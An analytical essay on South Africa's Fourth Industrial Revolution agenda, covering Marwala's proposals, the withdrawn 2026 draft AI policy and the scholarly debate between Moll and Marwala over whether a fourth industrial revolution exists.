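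The reviewer rejects both reasons. He writes that people in several African countries already speak Kiswahili, and that the continent could have a common language in ten or twenty years if the African Union made every member state teach it. He also thinks Africa has skilled innovators who need support from other Africans. He worries that without local networks, the United States will control Africans and have access to their security information.

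Marwala's language plan is unrealistic as it stands because the African Union can't impose a school subject on its members. The Union did make Kiswahili one of its working languages in 2022, and estimates of the number of speakers exceed 200 million.

However, language is a weak reason to give up. KakaoTalk dominates messaging in South Korea, a country of about 52 million people, without the government ever having to ban its foreign rivals. A platform can also offer its menus in many languages, as Facebook does.

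South Africa's own history supports the reviewer on skills. Mxit, a messaging service from Stellenbosch, had millions of users on basic phones in the 2000s. But people join the network their friends already use, and Mxit lost its users to WhatsApp and ended commercial operations in 2015. Marwala was therefore probably right that a new African social network would struggle, but for a different reason than those the reviewer reports. China's companies, by contrast, had a very large home market, and the state kept their main foreign competitors out of it.

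The passage matters for data sovereignty, a country's control over how others store, use and sell data about its people and institutions. If Africans stay on foreign platforms, foreign companies will hold their messages, contacts and searches, and African governments can control that data only through law. This can work to some extent, as Nigeria showed in 2024 when its competition authority fined Meta, Facebook's owner, $220 million over its treatment of Nigerian users and their data. But American law can require American companies to hand over data to US authorities even when they store it abroad, so keeping data in Johannesburg doesn't guarantee African control over it if an American company runs the data centre.

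Marwala was more ambitious about other technologies. IOL's *Fourth industrial revolution presidential commission hands over landmark report to Ramaphosa* reports that in August 2020, two months before the book came out, he urged South Africans to build 4IR technologies as well as use them. He could consistently encourage a program that monitors a mine and doubt a social network, because the program can succeed with one customer while the network needs millions of users.

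### The Commission's eight recommendations

Marwala was speaking in August 2020, as the Commission handed over its report. His 2023 article restated the Commission's eight recommendations "within the context of AI", and the two versions differ.

| The Commission in 2020 | Marwala's version in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Invest in people's skills | Educate South Africa on AI |
| Set up an AI institute | Establish the national AI institute |
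| Set up a platform for advanced manufacturing and new materials | Use AI to reindustrialise |
| Secure public data and make it available for innovation | Develop a data institute |
| Give incentives to future industries, platforms and applications | Give incentives for adopting AI |
| Build 4IR infrastructure | Build AI infrastructure |
| Review, amend and create policy and legislation | Educate lawmakers on AI |
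| Set up a council to coordinate the strategy | Develop the capacity to implement it |

The original list is broader. Its manufacturing platform would have worked on new materials for housing and electric vehicles, and its infrastructure included roads, water and power. The commissioners wanted to train lawmakers and also named acts to review, including a 1993 law on space.

The AI institute is the clearest result. It opened on 30 November 2022 as a partnership between the communications department and two universities, and Marwala said the partners had done it in record time (University of Johannesburg's *UJ, TUT and Department of Communications and Digital Technologies launch AI Institute*). By April 2024 it had three hubs and plans for a fourth at the military academy in Saldanha Bay (Mzekandaba, 2024). The number of hubs doesn't show how much useful research or training they produce.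 In November 2026, Ntshavheni cited the institute's launch as proof that South Africa wasn't starting from scratch.

The coordinating council has fared worse. The commissioners wanted it inside the Presidency, according to a summary of their report by the law firm Michalsons. South Africa has a committee of ministers on digital transformation, but in November 2026 Ramaphosa announced a new team, led by the Presidency, with authority to coordinate AI work across government. He probably would not have needed it if the existing arrangements were doing that job. He also warned that the team must not produce "reports without results".

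### The withdrawn AI policy

The eight recommendations also included new policy, but South Africa still has no national AI policy. The communications department published a framework in October 2024 as a first step, according to the OECD's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Institute of South Africa*. Cabinet approved a full draft on 25 March 2026, and the public could comment on it from 10 April to 10 June.

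Within weeks, the news outlet News24 found that several academic sources in the draft did not exist. Someone had evidently used a language model, which can invent references that look genuine, and not checked its output. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). The formal withdrawal followed in June (ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026)).

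A new draft is due before Cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). Parliament has had little chance to follow the work. In November the officials responsible told its communications committee that they had no mandate to brief members on the new draft (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

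Ramaphosa has given his government 90 days to write a separate AI action plan. Its four priorities are better public services, investment in AI infrastructure, local capabilities and preparation for risks. Mzekandaba notes that it is unclear how the plan will fit with the policy. It is due in February 2027, so the government may decide what to do with AI before it agrees on the rules.

The African Union has been quicker to agree on a plan. In July 2024 its Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy, which covers skills, computing, data and the risks of AI, and encourages governments to cooperate. The strategy leaves lawmaking and most of the spending to member states. One aim of its first phase, which runs to the end of 2026, is for countries to develop national AI strategies, but on the current timetable South Africa's policy will not be ready by then.

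## Is there a Fourth Industrial Revolution, and whom does the idea serve?

South Africa built a commission, a university programme and a national strategy around the 4IR without first settling whether such a revolution exists. Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, thinks it does not. He set out his case at length in 2022 and again, for scientists, in January 2023, when Marwala replied to him in the *South African Journal of Science*.

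The objection predates their exchange. When Schwab launched the term in January 2016, the American writer Jeremy Rifkin, who had published a book on the third industrial revolution, replied that the supposed fusion of physical, digital and biological systems was not new. He argued that digital technology had been turning sounds, pictures and even biological processes into information, and linking them in networks, for decades.

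### Five tests for an industrial revolution

Moll (2022), in *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, takes his definition from Britain between 1760 and 1850. Steam engines are only part of his account. Merchants who had sold cloth made in cottages moved production into factories, impoverished villagers moved to the towns, and enslaved Africans in the Americas grew the cotton. He concludes that an industrial revolution must show at least five things:

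- widespread and connected technological innovations
- a change in the work people do
- a change in relations between workers and employers, and in institutions such as trade unions
- a change in community life, especially in towns
- a change in world trade and the balance of power.

Moll accepts the first three revolutions by these tests. The second, for instance, brought the assembly line and legal trade unions. He rejects the fourth on all of them because he thinks today's social changes continue the third. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, middle-skill jobs fell from 42% of all jobs in 2000 to 32% in 2019. Union membership fell from 30% of employees in 1985 to 16% in 2019. Clothing companies still move their factories to wherever labour is cheapest, most recently to Ethiopia.

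The tests sensibly rule out calling every new gadget a revolution, but Moll doesn't apply them consistently. He expects work after the third revolution to be more meaningful and leave more leisure, and he treats the lack of this as evidence against a fourth. Yet he describes the first revolution as largely one of "industrialised human degradation" and still counts it as a revolution, so misery can't disqualify the fourth.

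Moll also reached his verdict early. He quotes the economic historian Lilian Knowles, who wrote in 1922 that "revolution" refers to how fundamental the change was, not how fast it happened. By Moll's own dates, the first industrial revolution took ninety years. An observer in Lancashire in 1770 would have found few factories and almost no industrial working class. Moll's evidence from 2022 supports the claim that society had not yet been through a fourth industrial revolution, which is weaker than calling the idea a myth.

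### Seven technologies and their ancestors

In the 2023 article, Moll concentrates on the first test. He searched Google and Google Scholar for "fourth industrial revolution" and noted every technology linked to it, until further pages added nothing new. He went through more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles, in July 2020 and again in August 2021. Scientists, other academics and the general public gave much the same lists.

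Moll then traced the history of seven technologies that came up often: AI, robotics, machine learning, the internet of things, big data, blockchain and "cyber-physical systems", in which computers monitor and steer machinery. He found that each had roots in the twentieth century. In 1957, Frank Rosenblatt built a neural network that could learn patterns, and the first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in 1961. In the early 1980s, staff at Carnegie Mellon University wired up a vending machine so that they could check from their desks whether the drinks were cold. Two researchers described the chain of records behind blockchain in 1991, long before Bitcoin. Moll concluded that all seven grew gradually out of the third revolution.

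The survey is a good way to find out what people mean by the 4IR, and the histories show that a lot of the marketing is exaggerated. But a technology's early ancestors don't show that its later growth was ordinary. Moll uses a different standard for the second revolution. In the longer paper he notes that steel and electricity existed before it, and that cheap steel and large-scale power generation were what counted. By that standard, Rosenblatt's date matters less than the date when neural networks became good and cheap enough to use widely. Moll even recommends the historian David Edgerton, who dates technologies by their use and notes that steam power was more important in Britain in 1900 than in 1800.

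### The book's everyday examples

*Closing the Gap* itself was easier for Moll to criticize. On pages 9 and 10, Marwala writes of an "unimaginably rapid, never-seen-before convergence" of technologies, but many of the examples Moll found in the later chapters are much more modest.

| Pages | Example |
|---|---|
| 82 | A Mercedes-Benz feature that warns drivers who may be tired |
| 95 | A Facebook feature for telling friends one is safe after a disaster |
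| 97 | An Instagram feature for trying on products digitally |
| 122 | Loan calculators on the websites of banks and estate agents |
| 125–126 | Tap-and-go card payment on the Gautrain, a commuter railway in Johannesburg and Pretoria |
| 187–188 | Software that makes lifelike film creatures, such as the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* |
| 210 | Wearable devices that measure heart rate or count steps |

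Marwala claims a convergence without precedent, so he needs some examples that would have been impossible in 1995. Few of the examples a critic chose from the book qualify. A loan calculator applies a formula that a bank clerk could work out by hand, and the first *Jurassic Park* film came out in 1993. The critic's choices may not be typical of the whole book, and familiar examples do suit general readers.

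Moll also corrects a claim Marwala made in a 2020 newspaper article, that each earlier revolution rested on a single technology while the fourth combines many. The British cotton industry needed spinning machines, mechanical looms, steam engines and the American cotton gin, which separated the fibre from the seeds. Faster weaving created a demand for faster spinning, which created a demand for more cleaned cotton. Industrial revolutions in general combine technologies, so this can't set the fourth apart.

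### The replies

In his reply, Marwala concedes that much of the technology evolved from the third revolution. He argues that scale and impact make a revolution, and that Moll is wrong to look for one "purely at the level of technology". The point about scale and impact is reasonable and answers Moll's family trees, but the criticism misreads him. Moll said at the outset that an industrial revolution is much more than technology, and that he was examining the technology separately because a fourth revolution would have to include a technological one.

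Marwala cites one piece of quantitative evidence, an analysis of American patents by Jongho Lee and Keun Lee (2021). They found that 4IR technologies were no "radical break" from earlier ones, but drew more on science and on a wider range of fields, and had longer cycles, meaning roughly that inventors build on older patents. These findings partly support both those who believe there is a fourth revolution and those who doubt it. The longer cycles are less encouraging for Marwala's hopes for Africa, because Keun Lee has argued elsewhere that latecomers catch up most easily in technologies with short cycles.

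Marwala's main example of impact is the pandemic, when universities moved online and researchers used AI to predict outbreaks and diagnose patients. The move online depended mostly on video calls and course websites, which belong to the third revolution by his own definition. The AI tools often worked poorly. In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues at Cambridge reviewed 62 studies of programs for detecting COVID-19 in chest scans and found that none of the programs were fit for clinical use. Moll grants that the pandemic sped up the use of digital technology but says, correctly, that this doesn't show a new revolution.

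Marwala also expects machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence eventually, and writes that this "very possibility" implies a revolution is already under way. That doesn't follow, since a possible event in 2050 can't show what was happening in 2023. But it was the most interesting point in his reply, because he named a change that would be hard to describe as more of the same.

Marwala's weakest argument is that the idea's success is evidence for it. Moll had written that the ideology of the 4IR had become "hegemonic" in business, politics and education, and Marwala answers that this "denotes another industrial revolution". But Moll meant it as a criticism that people repeat the idea without examining it. His longer paper gives examples, such as the sentence "the fourth revolution is unfolding before our eyes", which appears with much of the text around it on one website after another,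 including that of a firm selling help with audits. An idea's popularity can influence spending, as it did at the University of Johannesburg, but it doesn't show that the idea is true, since many institutions can plan for a revolution that never happens.

The other reply came from the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution South Africa, which belongs to a network set up by Schwab's World Economic Forum. In *Defining the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Ntlatlapa (2023) agrees with Moll about the technologies Moll chose, but objects that Schwab defined the 4IR by the fusion of technologies, so examining them one at a time misses the point. He mentions artificial organs, and devices that read or influence brain activity.

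Moll did discuss convergence, and he considered a robotic hand that responds to signals from the brain. He calls such inventions "revolutionary technologies", which change one field without changing society. But none of his seven technologies is biological, so Ntlatlapa has found a real gap. CRISPR gene editing, which dates from 2012, would have been a harder case for Moll than the internet of things.

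Moll (2023) answered both men that March in *Scientific revolution, industrial revolution, technological revolution or revolutionary technology?* He points out that robotics and the internet of things are already fusions of several technologies, and that Schwab's examples include a shirt that measures heart rate. He also accuses his critics of using "revolution" so loosely that it could cover fluoride toothpaste. This is a fair criticism of Marwala, who never says what evidence would count against a 4IR, but it doesn't address artificial organs.

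On machine intelligence, Moll replied that computers had long been better than people at calculation, as adding machines were in the early 1900s, but that even sophisticated ones seemed "incapable of common sense". Neither he nor Marwala mentioned ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

### The dispute after three more years of AI

AI's record since then supports Marwala more than Moll. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The month before, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The refutation came with a proof that software could check line by line, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Finding a proof that generations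 of mathematicians had missed is a different kind of achievement from doing sums faster than a clerk, which an adding machine can do.

This makes it hard to maintain that AI marks no technological revolution. Moll can still correctly say that today's systems descend from Rosenblatt's network, but if having precursors disqualified such a jump in ability, nothing in the second revolution would count either. His remark that AI is a field of research and "not technology per se" is also less convincing now that more than a billion people use it.

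His point about common sense was weakly supported even in 2023. He relied on a claim that people are smarter than "today's computers" because the brain has a better architecture for everyday tasks. The claim comes from a 1986 book edited by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who went on to recommend computing with networks modelled loosely on the brain. Today's language models are built from such networks, so the passage he quoted reads better as a forecast of their success than as evidence of a permanent limit.

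Mathematical proofs don't test common sense, however. Language models now handle most everyday reasoning in words, such as why someone walking to a job interview in the rain might want an umbrella, but they are less reliable when they have to act. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot, the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). By common sense, Moll also meant something emotional, a feeling for the world that grounds a person in it. Whether any machine has that feeling is a separate question that proofs can't settle.

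The record doesn't vindicate everything on Marwala's side either. In 2023 he argued from online lectures and a forecast. The forecast was right, but that doesn't make the lectures a revolution. Most of the progress has been in software and chips, which fits an "AI revolution", or even a late stage of the digital one, at least as well as it fits Schwab's fusion of the physical, digital and biological worlds. There are also signs of that fusion, which is the kind of evidence Ntlatlapa needed. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, and that some of the proteins had shown evidence of binding to their targets in laboratory tests.

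Moll's claim about society needs separate judgment, because four of his five tests concern work, class, community and world power, and a solved problem in mathematics changes none of these by itself. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about one for every 800 people in the American labour force, and unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November. Companies may also be hiring fewer people because of AI, which a count of layoffs would miss. But nothing yet resembles the move from cottage to factory. On the evidence of late 2026, Moll was wrong about the technology but may still be right that there has been no fourth industrial revolution in his sense.

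### The political objection

Moll's deeper complaint is that the idea serves those who promote it. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: A New Ideology* (2022), he argues that it presents a troubled world economy as the start of a bright new age. He argues that people then see social change as a product of technology rather than something they could decide through politics, and overlook poorer countries' continuing role as suppliers of cheap labour. He quotes Alison Gillwald, a South African specialist in digital policy, who called the 4IR "one of the most successful lobbying and policy influence instruments of our time".

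An idea can suit the powerful and still be true, so this criticism doesn't help to show that there is no revolution. It has some support as an account of how the idea has worked in South Africa, since the 4IR was taken for granted in the Commission's terms of reference. It is less fair to the book. On page 115 Marwala writes that unequal access to technology must not become "a new exclusionary barrier", and Moll acknowledges that both Marwala and Schwab warn about inequality, though he thinks they play it down.

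Moll also emphasises Marwala's dustbin warning, which in its 2018 wording consigned those who failed to master the revolution to "the dustbin of backwardness". Moll reads this as casting out the half of humanity that elites have long marginalised, along with many people in the other half who once had fairly stable jobs. Marwala more likely meant to warn people he wanted to help, but he worded it in a way that blames them for a failure that may have more to do with power cuts and a lack of money than with a lack of effort.

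Everisto Benyera, a political scientist at the University of South Africa, goes further in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Recolonisation of Africa* (2021). He argues that outsiders took Africa's people through the slave trade, then its land and minerals through colonialism, and are now taking its data. He calls this the "coloniality of data", meaning the unequal power that comes from using and abusing the data people generate online. African newspapers lose advertisers to Facebook and African taxi firms lose passengers to Uber, so income moves abroad. He predicts that Africa will benefit least from the 4IR and suffer the most harm.

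Unlike Moll, Benyera believes the 4IR is real, so their arguments can't simply be combined. His comparison with colonial plunder also has limits. A country that loses its gold no longer has it, but a Kenyan whose messages a company copies keeps both the messages and the use of the service. The harm lies in who controls the copies and who profits from them, which law and taxation can partly change. Some of the history is also unreliable. Benyera repeats the claim that fourteen former colonies pay France a colonial tax. No such tax exists, though countries using the CFA franc have had to keep part of their foreign reserves with the French treasury. The narrower, useful part of his argument is that Africans can adopt a technology widely while most of the profit and control go elsewhere.

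*Digital Capitalism and its Limits* (Satgar, 2025), a collection from Wits University Press, looks more closely at particular workplaces. According to *The promise of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Langeveldt, 2026), it includes studies of Uber drivers and delivery workers who organise against management by algorithm, and of digital platforms through which multinational companies direct South African waste pickers. Alex Mashilo, who has been a car worker and a union negotiator, writes about robots and bargaining power in the motor industry. These cases may count against Moll. If software now assigns tasks and judges performance, the work and the relations between workers and employers are both changing, and those are two of his five tests.

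The editor, Vishwas Satgar, writes in the online magazine Bot Populi that the 4IR is a "class project" of the largest digital companies, which need a new source of profit. He would stop some uses of the technology, put others under democratic control and strictly regulate the rest. This is more practical than Benyera's position, but Satgar gives governments little help in deciding which uses belong in which group.

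### Does the case for adoption need the name?

The best reply to these critics came in May 2023 from Mbiza and Sinha, two of Marwala's former colleagues at the University of Johannesburg. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: Conceptual paradox or catalyst for achieving the Sustainable Development Goals?*, they admit that the 4IR is a poor match for earlier industrial revolutions and that AI and automation have eliminated jobs and widened inequality. They still think South Africa needs the technology, and they answer the charge that the 4IR is a Western agenda by pointing to independent work on AI in China, East Asia and parts of India.

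The technology isn't only Western, but Benyera's worry is about ownership, and he lists Huawei and Alibaba among the companies extracting African data. Mbiza and Sinha are more persuasive about African inventors. They cite Ubuntu, a free operating system used worldwide that was founded by the South African entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth, although the company behind it has its headquarters in London.

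Mbiza and Sinha's best argument is about electricity. Some South Africans had said that a country with power cuts should finish the third revolution before starting on a fourth. Mbiza and Sinha reply that power lines last for decades, so engineers who are building or replacing a grid should plan for sensors and automatic control from the start, because adding them later costs much more. This is a good reason to think about AI early, and it answers critics who treat adoption as a distraction from basic needs. The argument holds whether the result is a third, fourth or fifth revolution, and they come close to saying so when they write that "4IR or similar thinking" will be vital.

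Most of Marwala's proposals would still make sense without the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Children need to read, clinics need electricity and governments could share more of their data, whatever historians call the period. In 2023 he restated the Commission's recommendations in terms of AI alone, and President Ramaphosa's latest plan is an AI action plan rather than a Fourth Industrial Revolution plan.

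The name helped at first because it gave ministers one phrase for a confusing range of technologies and probably made it easier to find money for them. It also put blockchain and quantum computing on the same list as tools that a clinic could use immediately. Moll insists that the dispute is more than semantic, and he is right in one respect, because the claim that Africa missed three revolutions and must not miss the fourth gets its urgency from numbering them. Without the numbering, Marwala would have to show, for each system, what a mine or a hospital would gain, what it would cost, and who would own the result.
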